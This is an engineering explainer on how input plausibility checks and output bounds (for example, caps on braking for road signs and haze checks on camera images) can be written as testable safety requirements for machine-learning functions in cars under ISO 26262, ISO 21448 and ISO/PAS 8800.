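# Input plausibility checks and output bounds as safety requirements for AI in vehicles

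## What input checks and output bounds do in a vehicle's AI system

Carmakers use machine learning in functions that read road signs, keep a car in its lane, brake before a collision or estimate the charge left in a battery. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it reproduces a set of examples, but the trained model can still give a wrong answer when every part of the car works as intended. Two kinds of safeguard limit the harm from such errors. An input plausibility check tests, during driving, whether an input is believable and within the range engineers specified. An output bound limits the value, rate of change, duration or physical effect of the AI system's output. Engineers can write both as safety requirements under the road-vehicle standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

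### From the camera to the brakes

A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, and its neural network identifies a stop sign in the camera images. Before the car slows, its software must determine whether the image was fit to act on and how hard the car may brake in response. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, follows a similar sign detector from the camera to the brakes.

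The camera delivers a stream of frames. Pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. The AI model, here a neural network, draws a box around each object it detects and attaches a label such as "stop sign". In most detectors, post-processing then removes duplicate and low-scoring boxes. These steps form the AI system. Its results go to an object database, which merges them with data from other sources and tracks each object over time. A decision component reads the database and sends commands to the controllers of the brakes and steering.

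Checks can sit at several points along this chain. Hawkins puts one in the pre-processing, which may reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a camera with dead pixels or other detectable damage. A rejection can trigger a safe state in the wider vehicle system, and engineers can develop the network assuming it never receives such images. Another check can run beside the network and compare each image with the training data. Further along, software can check whether a detected sign has a possible size and position. Hawkins mentions that the car's GPS location can help here, by estimating how likely a stop sign is at that spot. Because a detection is both the network's output and the decision component's input, a check at this point covers both.

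The output bound limits how hard the car can brake in response to the network's decision. To stop from 50 km/h within 80 metres, the range at which Hawkins's example requires reliable detection, a car needs a steady deceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared, which is gentle. If the network first detects the sign at 15 metres, the car needs about 6.4, which is an emergency stop. With braking for road signs capped at 3.5, an invented figure, the car would take about 28 metres to stop, ignoring reaction delay, and would overrun the line by some 13 metres if the sign were real. But if the network had mistaken an advertising board for a sign, the cap would make the stop much milder for the driver behind.

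That trade-off matters because a needless stop is itself dangerous. Hawkins points to rear-end collisions and to other drivers who swerve out to overtake. The cap also has to apply to a single purpose, because a limit that suits road signs would be dangerous if it also restrained emergency braking for a pedestrian. ISO (2022) gives an example of how engineers can choose such a limit for a lane-keeping function that steers when it should not. They can compare the unwanted steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle, and limit how strongly the function can steer accordingly.

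Checks can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is when a check lets through an input or output that it should have stopped, and a false alarm is when it stops one that was acceptable. False alarms can be dangerous too, because they trigger a fallback, which is the action the vehicle takes instead of following the AI system. In traffic, that fallback may be sudden braking.

### Why a learned model needs them

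A programmer can read a conventional braking routine line by line and find the condition that triggers it. A neural network's code describes only how to multiply and add numbers. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of them, and no single parameter stands for "stop sign". *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) calls most such models largely opaque and holds that neither inspection nor formal methods can establish whether a model meets its safety requirements. This is slightly overstated, because Hawkins uses formal verification evidence from a tool called DeepCert to support a narrow claim about how the sign detector copes with artificial haze of a stated strength. Formal verification is possible there because such haze has a mathematical definition, which a requirement such as "recognises stop signs on British roads" lacks.

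An experiment by Skoglund and colleagues illustrates how hard it can be to predict a network's response to faulty inputs. Their network estimates a battery's state of charge from voltage, current and temperature. They held single bits of these sensor values permanently at 0 or 1, as a hardware fault might, and compared the estimates with those from clean data. With bits held at 0, the temperature values were corrupted most, yet temperature faults changed the estimates least and voltage faults changed them most. An engineer who judged the danger by the size of the input error would have ranked the sensors wrongly. The experiment covers one pre-trained network and data from one type of battery cell, so the ranking should not be generalized, but rankings for other networks and cells are probably also hard to predict.

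Developers usually respond to opacity with testing, but a test result holds only for inputs like those in the test. Hawkins's sign detector was trained on roughly 52,000 images of German roads, taken with a different camera from the target vehicle's. The developers removed signs that do not occur in Britain and added synthetic rain, glare and fog where real samples were scarce. They required a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes fit. The network they selected met this requirement up to a haze strength of 0.5. The result is not evidence that it would do so in thicker haze.

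Hawkins notes that a finding of this kind may lead the developers to renegotiate what the system has to do, for instance to require operation only up to a certain level of fog. An input check enforces that limit on the road: while the car moves, software checks whether conditions are still within the range covered by the test evidence. The check can't use the 0.5 directly because it is a strength setting for artificial haze, so someone has to find a corresponding quantity in the live image or from another sensor.

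Input checks and output bounds are architectural measures, which leave the model unchanged but change how its errors can affect the vehicle. Development measures, such as more data, better labels or a different network, make the model err less often. According to Hawkins's account of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's document on AI in vehicles, developers may use either kind of measure or a combination, provided they argue that their choice is effective.

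A safeguard built into the system's architecture can be far simpler than the model, so engineers can place the safety requirements on a part small enough to develop to a high standard. Skoglund and colleagues describe a well-known pattern, sometimes called a safety cage, in which a separate monitor without AI restricts a complex function to safe outputs. Their battery monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before an error leads to thermal runaway, the self-heating that can destroy a battery.

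For this pattern, Skoglund and colleagues require that the monitor be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex function. Otherwise, the complex function keeps some of the safety requirements. In the stop sign example, a braking cap can soften a stop for a sign that does not exist, but it cannot help when the network misses a real sign, because there is no braking command to cap. Unless another source, such as a map, supplies the sign, the network must still detect it, so Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of frames. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested how well their own monitor works and list this as future work.

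### Three standards and what each covers

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which ISO summarises as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The faults may be random, such as a failed memory cell, or systematic, such as a programming mistake. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which identifies hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and sets a safety goal for each, such as preventing unintended hard braking. The series assumes that a function is safe as long as it does what its designers intended, so it does not cover a network that mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign without any fault in the system.

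The same analysis gives each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers rate a hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly people could be injured, exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the driving situation arises, and controllability (C1 to C3, C3 being the worst) is how well the people involved can avert the harm. Only the highest rating on all three gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, and below A ordinary quality management suffices. If a team rates unintended hard braking on a motorway S3, E4 and C3, the goal is ASIL D. If the team has evidence that following drivers can normally avoid a collision, the controllability rating becomes C2 and the goal becomes ASIL C.

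An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must specify, build and test whatever serves a safety goal. A network does not earn an ASIL by being accurate. Adding an output bound does not lower the ASIL, because the hazard analysis rates the function without its internal safety mechanisms. If engineers rely on the bound to meet an ASIL D goal, the bound must meet ASIL D requirements.

ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour even when nothing is broken. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), it applies where safety depends on understanding the surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, as in emergency braking and automated driving. In one of its examples, which resembles the stop-sign case, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a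 road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds". The weakness is the system's poor perception, and the circumstance that exposes it is called the triggering condition. An output bound would limit X and Y.

A single check often serves both standards. A black image may come from a broken camera, which is a fault, or from an unlit road at night, which is a triggering condition for a network that performs poorly in the dark. The same darkness test can cover both cases, but engineers have to justify it under each standard, and the right reaction may differ.

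ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, tailors or extends the other two documents for the AI elements of a vehicle, according to its introduction. It also covers functions that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. Hazard analysis remains part of the vehicle-level work under the other standards. ISO explains that the document is general because AI has so many uses, and changes so fast, that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk are not possible. The document focuses instead on the principles behind an assurance argument, which is a structured case, specific to each project, that the AI elements are safe. A reader interested in checks and bounds would start with the sections listed in its table of contents on refining the definition of the input space, restricting the occurrence of AI output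 insufficiencies, and technical safety measures during operation.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the AI models inside it. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, everything outside the AI system, and any component inside it that is not an AI model. ISO 21448 also applies where the function relies on complex sensors. A safeguard can fall under ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO 26262, depending on how engineers build it, because ISO includes AI that serves as a safety mechanism in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

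| Part | Main document | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, wiring, processor | ISO 26262 | A connector breaks |
| Pre-processing with fixed rules | ISO 26262 | The resizing code contains a mistake |
| AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 | An advertising board comes out as a stop sign |
| Monitor with fixed rules | ISO 26262 | The braking cap fails to act |
| Monitor that contains a learned model | ISO/PAS 8800 | An unfamiliar image passes as familiar |
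| Perception and braking function as a whole | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Glare leads to a needless stop |

A fixed-rule monitor can run exactly as programmed and still have a badly chosen threshold. This is an insufficiency of specification, which ISO 21448 covers, and fault-focused testing under ISO 26262 could miss it. Hawkins draws a similar boundary in the sign-detector example, which covers errors caused by the network's insufficiencies, on the assumption that the developers deal with hardware failures and computing platform faults elsewhere.

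### The status of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue with less formal agreement than an International Standard needs. Its use is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. ISO published it on 13 December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. A plan to split it into a multi-part specification failed when the proposal for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* was abandoned on 16 March 2026.

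ISO chose to develop full International Standards, in a series numbered 8800, and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is meant to set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts will refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Both are at stage 20.00, the start of ISO's preparatory phase, which comes before the committee draft, public enquiry and final approval. Two technical reports have also been in progress since 2 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists one as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and the other covers evaluation methods and metrics. ISO has also marked ISO 21448 for revision. For now, teams writing requirements for checks and bounds can work from the 2024 specification. It helps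 to cite its clauses by edition, since the numbering may change in the new series.

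## Deriving the requirements and defining the permitted inputs

Engineers derive these requirements by starting with something the car must not do and working out what each component has to achieve to prevent it, until every requirement contains a quantity that a tester can measure. In the stop-sign use case, Hawkins does this for the detector. He mentions an image check but gives no limits for it, and he writes no output bound, so engineers still have to derive the limits and the bound.

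### From a vehicle hazard to limits on the detector

The car in the use case can do harm by driving past a stop sign or by braking for one that does not exist. For missed signs, Hawkins starts from a vehicle-level safety analysis that limits how many the car may miss per 1,000 miles, but he does not give the limit. If the limit were one missed sign, and the car encountered 200 signs over that distance, the permitted probability of missing any single sign would be 0.5%.

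That probability applies to each sign, but the detector produces a result for every frame, so the system architect must decide how many detections of the same sign the decision component needs before it acts. The required detection distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking in bad road conditions, and must leave room for a comfortable stop. The first requirement is therefore that the detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.

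A detector can find signs in 95% of frames and still miss more than 0.5% of signs. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the car records about 58 frames over 80 metres, so the detector may miss the sign in three of them, which does no harm if the misses are scattered. But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also scores 95%, and it misses 5% of signs, ten times the limit in the example. Misses tend to cluster like this because the same dirt or overhanging branch appears in every frame of the same sign.

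A limit on misses across consecutive frames closes part of the gap. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in simulation. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, taken at ten per second, SMIRK's detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. A detector that missed 5% of frames at random would not meet this requirement, because only 97.7% of its sequences would pass.

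For the second hazard, Hawkins writes that where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, or that it must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow any number of false signs at 98% confidence. The first reading is more likely, since it matches the form of the 95% requirement. Even under that reading, a detector running at ten frames per second could report up to 360 false signs an hour, so the decision component has to require several detections before it brakes. A clearer wording would be "In frames without a stop sign at the location, the detector shall report one in fewer than 1%." SMIRK's limit is ten times lower, at 0.1 false detections per hundred images.

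The third requirement is that the detector must place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the position determines which vehicles the sign applies to. Hawkins gives the example of a sign for drivers leaving a motorway. If the system places it over the main carriageway, a car staying on the motorway may brake abruptly.

The step from vehicle-level risk to component figures is the weakest part of this chain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable vehicle risk into error rates for the AI component. It says nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. The use case has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hawkins names the factors behind the 95% but not the permitted number of misses, so nobody can recalculate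 the figure.

### Whether one score can replace the three limits

Hawkins next converts the three requirements into one for the people who train the network, which must detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. He describes this score as a weighted combination of the three and says the developers must justify the threshold.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) explain how the score works in *One Metric to Measure them All*. A program compares each box the detector draws with the box a human labeller drew, and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 in total, which gives 0.6. If the ratio exceeds a set value, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct. Other detections count as false, and labelled signs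 without a match count as missed.

The program then calculates precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector found. It discards detections below a set confidence score, and lowering that cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one class of object. The mean of these areas over all classes is the mean average precision.

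A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the 95% requirement. Precision never exceeds 1, so the area under the curve cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. A detector that never reports a false sign but misses 10% of real ones can score exactly 0.90. If the test images show signs within 80 metres, this detector passes the composite requirement and fails the first safety requirement. Requiring a score above 0.95 would exclude this case, but it would only show that the detector reaches 95% recall at some cut-off, possibly one with many false detections. The car runs at a single cut-off, which SMIRK's developers set at 0.448 to meet the limit on false detections.

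The limit on false detections does not follow from the score either, because precision depends on how many test frames contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames. In a test with 1,000 frames of each kind, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, so its precision is 99%. On a road where one frame in a thousand contains a stop sign, the same detector makes about 9,990 false detections for every 950 correct ones, and its precision falls below 9%. Hawkins warns that verification data should not be balanced the way training data is.

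Position is the hardest to recover. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box overlap too poor to meet the required score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that every position error above 1.2 metres produces a poor overlap, and this is often false. If the system estimates a sign's distance from its size in the image, a box with half the correct area still has an overlap of 0.5, but it places a sign that is 80 metres away at 113 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres at that range requires an overlap of about 0.97. A system that gets distance from a map or lidar avoids this problem, but then the overlap is not evidence about position.

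Averaging over classes can also hide a weakness. The German images have 43 classes, and if 42 of them score 0.91 while stop signs score 0.50, the average is still just over 0.90. Hawkins's wording limits the requirement to stop signs, so developers should report that class separately.

Oksuz and colleagues show the general problem with three detectors that have the same average precision but different faults. Their alternative adds up the missed objects, the false detections and the position errors of the correct detections, then divides the sum by the total number of missed objects, false detections and correct detections. The score can be split into three components, so an engineer can see which one is poor. But recall treats all objects alike. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of four vehicles. Its recall is 50% whether or not the two it missed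 are about to collide with the car. The paper therefore calculates recall separately for objects at imminent risk of collision and for those that could collide later.

A composite score is still useful for comparing candidate networks during training, and Hawkins also uses it for that. For acceptance, developers should test the three limits separately, at the cut-off the car will use. SMIRK's developers set separate limits: a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, the limits on false detections and on sequences, and a position error of at most 50 centimetres.

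### Two descriptions of the permitted inputs

These figures hold only for some range of inputs, which engineers have to describe before they can check inputs against it. Hawkins describes it in two ways. The semantic input space is the driving environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, written as an operational design domain in the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic input space covers the format and characteristics of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. It also includes the noise, darkness and dead pixels for which the pre-processing may reject an image.

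An image can meet the quality requirements and still fall outside the permitted domain, or the reverse. A clear view of a snow-covered road has the right resolution and little noise, but it lies outside a domain that excludes snow. A sunny country road photographed through a cracked lens lies inside the domain, but the data are unfit. Image quality is also easier for software to check, because a program can read resolution, brightness and noise from the frame itself. It has to infer rain or road type, and the inference can be wrong.

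A semantic description of the domain can be very narrow. SMIRK's covers only rural single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case.

Hawkins's domain is wider. His second requirement is that the network maintain the score of 0.90 across six features of the environment. The right-hand column below, added to his list, proposes a quantity that a check could measure.

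| Feature | Levels in the use case | Possible quantity for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | Rainfall in millimetres per hour |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | Angle between the sun and the camera's axis |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | Illuminance in lux |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | None before the sign is found |
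| Damage | none, minor, severe | None before the sign is found |

Without units, nobody can decide whether a foggy morning counts as "medium" or "high", or whether the requirement applies to it. The last two rows probably describe the sign. If so, no input check can enforce a limit on them, because software cannot measure how much of a sign is hidden until it has found the sign. The network has to handle these conditions by itself.

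The list also grows quickly when engineers combine its rows. The levels give 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. His 52,000 images would provide fewer than one per case if spread over all the combinations and 43 classes of sign. Some combinations cannot occur, but the large number of cases explains why his developers needed synthetic images and chose particular combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, for extra testing.

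### Narrowing the input space after a weak result

Hawkins used the method in *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) to find the haze limit of 0.5, beyond which the network misses its required score. *DeepCert* simulates haze by mixing each pixel with a fog colour. At level ε, the new pixel value is (1 − ε) times the original plus ε times the fog colour. The image is unchanged at 0 and a uniform block of colour at 1, while at 0.5 every difference in brightness is halved.

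Paterson and colleagues trained networks to tell seven speed-limit signs apart and increased the haze step by step. At extreme haze the image became a uniform block of colour, which two of the networks assigned to one of the seven classes, so their accuracy for that class barely fell as the image disappeared. A classifier of this kind always gives an answer, even when the input is unusable, so a check outside the network has to reject the image.

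The requirement that follows from the 0.5 result is:

> While the vehicle relies on the camera to find stop signs, the input check shall recognise haze above level 0.5 and reject the image.

This requirement is an inference from Hawkins's test result. The use case does not include it, and it is not yet testable.

Engineers first have to translate the 0.5 into a visibility. In the standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast, the fog is mild, with a visibility (the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains) of about 350 metres. A sign 20 metres away in the same fog loses only about 16%. A single limit for the whole image would therefore be too strict for near signs or too lenient for far ones. Engineers could instead base the visibility limit on the distance at which the car must detect the sign. That distance is shorter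 at lower speeds. The conversion assumes even fog and pixel values proportional to light, so a team would have to confirm it with real images.

The limit also needs a margin, because 0.5 is the haze level at which the average score reaches its minimum, and some images fail at lower levels. In a sample of results that Paterson and colleagues list for two of their smaller networks, the haze level at which the network first gave a wrong answer ranged from 0.225 to 0.830. If the haze estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the check should reject images with an estimated haze of 0.4 or more. Other conditions may lower the limit further. The 0.5 result comes from a test that varied only haze, and a network that works at that level in daylight may not work when there is also glare.

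The number also warrants caution because Hawkins applies the method to a detector and measures mean average precision, whereas Paterson and colleagues developed it for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and measured accuracy. In the 2021 experiments, formal verification covered 30 images and two small networks, while tests covered larger networks. The result for Hawkins's much larger detector therefore probably rests mainly on tests, which cover only some haze levels and cannot exclude a failure between them.

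If a network performs poorly in fog, developers can narrow the permitted inputs, or they can collect more foggy images and retrain. They can also use two networks. Paterson and colleagues found that one of their two best networks was more accurate in light haze and the other was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. They suggested that a car with a haze sensor could switch between them. This extends the permitted range but still leaves a limit, since the second network also fails at some haze level.

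### Dividing the work between model, input check and output bound

Now that the haze limit is set, the requirements for both hazards can be assigned to three parts of the system. The first column of requirements comes from Hawkins. The other two follow from the haze result and the invented braking cap of 3.5 metres per second squared in the earlier example.

| Hazard | Detector | Input check | Output bound |
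|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives past a stop sign | Find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 m | Reject images with too much haze and tell the vehicle that sign detection is unavailable | No help |
| Car brakes for a sign that does not exist | Report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames; position within 1.2 m | Reject images outside the tested range | Limit braking for signs to 3.5 m/s² |

If the detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames it receives but the input check rejects 10% of frames, the car has a detection in only 85.5% of frames, even though the detector passes its own test. A rejected frame inside the permitted input space therefore has to count as a miss. The engineers can divide the 5% allowance for misses between the detector and the check, for instance by requiring the detector to succeed in 97% of admitted frames and the check to reject no more than 2% of acceptable ones,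 which gives 95.1% overall. Outside the permitted input space, the 95% requirement no longer applies and the vehicle needs a fallback.

SMIRK divides responsibility differently. Its developers start from one vehicle-level requirement: the car shall brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector is responsible for the "if" and must identify pedestrians once the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds. A check that rejects images unlike the training data is responsible for the "only if". The system has this extra protection against needless braking because, according to the hazard analysis, drivers can usually brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

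The split leaves two gaps. First, a traffic cone that resembles a pedestrian closely enough to pass both the detector and the check still triggers the brakes, because the check can only reject what looks unfamiliar. Second, if the check wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it cancels braking. SMIRK's design makes the second gap worse because the check's rejection of an object is permanent. If the check rejects a real pedestrian in the first frame in which the detector finds them, later and clearer frames cannot restore braking. SMIRK's listed requirements set no separate limit on how often the check may reject a pedestrian, and such a system needs one.

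The output bound also affects the detector's requirement. With braking capped at 3.5 metres per second squared and a reaction delay of one second, a car at 50 km/h needs about 41 metres to stop, well within the 80 metres. At about 73 km/h, it needs all 80. Above that speed, the car overruns the line even if the detector just meets its requirement and the cap works perfectly. Engineers must then raise the cap, extend the detection range or exclude higher speeds from the operational design domain.

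### A form for requirements that can be tested

A requirement for a check or bound should state six things: the condition under which it applies, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the time allowed for detection, the reaction and the ASIL. The table lists these for the haze check and the braking cap. The times, the 99% and the cap are illustrative.

| Element | Input check for haze | Output bound on braking |
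|---|---|---|
| Condition | Car is moving and relies on the camera for stop signs | The only reason for braking is a road sign |
| Quantity | Haze at 80 m, estimated for each frame | Deceleration command sent to the brakes |
| Threshold | Above 0.4; the check must recognise at least 99% of images above 0.5 | Above 3.5 m/s² |
| Detection time | 0.5 s from the moment the haze exceeds the limit | Before the command reaches the brakes |
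| Reaction | Reject the image and report sign detection as unavailable | Replace the command with 3.5 m/s² and record the event |
| ASIL | From the safety goal on stopping at signs | From the safety goal on unintended hard braking |

The detection time matters because the car keeps moving while the check runs, covering about 7 metres in half a second at 50 km/h. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example that shows how this element can go wrong. The example concerns a function that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel only on certain roads. A perception module calculates its confidence that the car is on such a road at least five times a second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. This requirement contains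 a quantity, a threshold, a time and a reaction. But at five calculations a second, up to 200 milliseconds can pass before the module detects a change in conditions. The 100 milliseconds start only after that, so the requirement should limit the total of the two times.

Another of their requirements is unclear about what counts as a classification. It sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications of the road and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 false ones and the second allows only one, unless a "classification" means something longer than a single output. Writers can avoid this by stating what they are counting, such as frames, signs, hours or kilometres.

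The ASIL alone is not enough for the safety case. In the same example, a car is driving on a road that resembles a motorway and runs next to one, and it wrongly locates itself on the motorway. It offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates this event S2, E2 and C2, which is below ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero. For a check of this kind, the sixth element should contain "no ASIL" and the risk limit that the check helps to meet. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of such a limit.

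The form can also turn a vague requirement into a useful one. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous*, apply hazard analysis to neural-network perception. Against false obstacles and similar errors, they set this safety goal: "Ensure plausibility checks are applied to perception outputs to avoid incorrect vehicle behavior". It names a method, where a safety goal should name the vehicle behaviour to prevent, and a tester cannot tell which checks would satisfy it. For the stop-sign detector, with invented figures, it could become:

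> On roads covered by the map, the monitor shall calculate the distance from each detected stop sign to the nearest mapped junction. If the distance exceeds 25 metres, the monitor shall withhold the detection from the decision component within 100 milliseconds, and record it. The monitor shall meet the ASIL of the safety goal "no unintended hard braking".

The rewritten version is easier to criticise. A reviewer will notice that the monitor would discard temporary stop signs at roadworks far from any junction, a case that nothing in the vague version points to. The team can then change the reaction, for instance to gentle braking while the car collects more frames.

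### Reporting weak regions to the vehicle team

The developers of the AI system usually cannot decide what the car should do in fog. As Hawkins describes ISO/PAS 8800, they must tell the developers of the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements or meets them only in part of the input space. A separate work product records the known weaknesses and the parts of the input space where they occur. The table of contents of the standard's 2024 draft places refinement of the input space in the clause on deriving AI safety requirements, so the two tasks are done together. Skoglund and colleagues likewise call for repeated feedback between the AI system and the surrounding system's safety concept.

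A report needs to be more specific than "the detector is weak in fog". For the haze example, an entry would include the haze level above which the detector misses its required score (0.5), the corresponding visibility (roughly 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away), and a note that this conversion has not been confirmed on real images. It would name the affected requirement, finding stop signs, and give the measured performance on both sides of the limit, because a drop from 0.90 to 0.88 calls for a different response than a drop to 0.30. It would also describe how the car can recognise the condition and how often the check fails to do so.

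The vehicle team can use such an entry to choose among several measures. It can limit speed in fog, so that the car only needs to find signs at a shorter distance. It can add a second source, such as a map of stop signs, or exclude fog from the operational design domain. If the team excludes fog, the car may still encounter it, since fog can form during a journey. The team then has to provide a fallback for a car that is already moving when the check starts to reject images, and estimate how often this will happen.

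Each of these choices changes the requirements for the AI developers. If the team limits speed in fog to 30 km/h, a car with the same braking cap and reaction delay needs about 18 metres to stop. The detector then only has to find signs at a much shorter range, where the same fog removes less contrast, so the haze check can accept thicker fog. But the developers have to test the detector again under the new conditions, because the 0.5 limit came from images chosen for the old conditions.

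## Checking sensor signals for believable values

A battery voltage is a single number that software can test with a formula. Formula checks suit AI systems with a few measured inputs, like the battery-charge estimator that Skoglund and colleagues tested. To estimate the haze in a camera image, software has to process a whole frame of pixels. Camera images also need learned detectors, because no formula describes what an ordinary street looks like.

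### How a sensor can be wrong

According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 lists four typical sensor failure modes: out of range, offset, stuck at a value within the valid range, and oscillation. Suppose the true voltage of a battery cell is 3.70 V. A broken wire may produce an out-of-range reading of 0 V. With an offset of −0.10 V, the sensor reports 3.60 V. A stuck sensor keeps reporting 3.70 V while the cell discharges to 3.20 V, and an oscillating sensor swings between 3.50 and 3.90 V. Each reading from the last three faults looks plausible by itself.

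Errors within the valid range are probably common. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that 20% of random failures in one of its automotive temperature sensors come from excessive offset, 25% from excessive gain error (which multiplies the reading by a wrong factor) and 15% from faulty communication with the rest of the electronics. The company based these estimates on failure modes listed in standards, the size and complexity of the circuits and engineering judgement, so they are not counts of sensors that failed in cars.

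### The checks and their formulas

In the table, x is the current reading, p is the previous one, and Δt is the time between them. The letters c and q are the counters in the current and previous messages, and f is a formula that predicts x from other signals. The remaining letters are limits that engineers choose.

| Check | Condition the signal must meet | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Range | min ≤ x ≤ max | Broken wire, short circuit |
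| Rate of change | abs(x − p) / Δt ≤ r | Sudden jumps, fast oscillation |
| Stuck value | highest − lowest of the last N readings ≥ s | Frozen signal |
| Age | current time − time of measurement ≤ T | Delayed or missing data |
| Sequence | 1 ≤ (c − q) mod 256 ≤ k | Repeated or lost messages |
| Redundant sensors | abs(x₁ − x₂) ≤ d | Offset or stuck value in one sensor |
| Physical relation | abs(x − f(other signals)) ≤ d | Offset, drift or stuck value in one of the signals |

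Range checks need separate limits for the sensor, the battery and the training data, because a value outside each set of limits can indicate a different problem. Many sensors use only part of their electrical range, for instance 0.5 to 4.5 V on a 5 V supply, so a signal at 0 or 5 V points to a wiring fault and the software should ignore the sensor. A plausible signal that puts the cell at 4.6 V may mean the cell is dangerously overcharged, and the software should protect the battery. A temperature of 40 °C is normal for a battery, but an estimator trained only at lower temperatures may be unreliable there.

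A rate check compares consecutive readings, so it detects a jump to a wrong value but passes again if the signal stays there. The software therefore has to store the fault. The check works well for temperature, since a battery cell cannot warm by 20 °C in a tenth of a second, but poorly for current, which can rise sharply in that time when the driver accelerates. Detecting oscillation too slow to exceed the rate limit requires a different test, such as counting how often the signal reverses direction within a few seconds.

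The stuck-value check relies on the slight fluctuation in real measurements. A voltage reading that repeats to the last digit for ten seconds is therefore suspicious. But a parked car draws almost no current, so a coarse sensor may correctly report 0.0 A for hours and trigger a false alarm. Engineers can avoid this by applying the check only when another signal changes, for example by requiring the voltage reading to change when the current changes by more than 10 A.

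Age and sequence checks apply to the messages that carry readings between control units. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes common specifications for vehicle software. Under its *E2E Protocol Specification*, the sender can add a counter, a data identifier and a checksum to each message. The receiver treats an unchanged counter as a repeated message and an increase of one as normal. Because some messages may get lost, it also accepts larger increases up to a set limit and reports an error above that limit. It uses the identifier to detect data from the wrong source and the checksum to detect bits that changed on the way.

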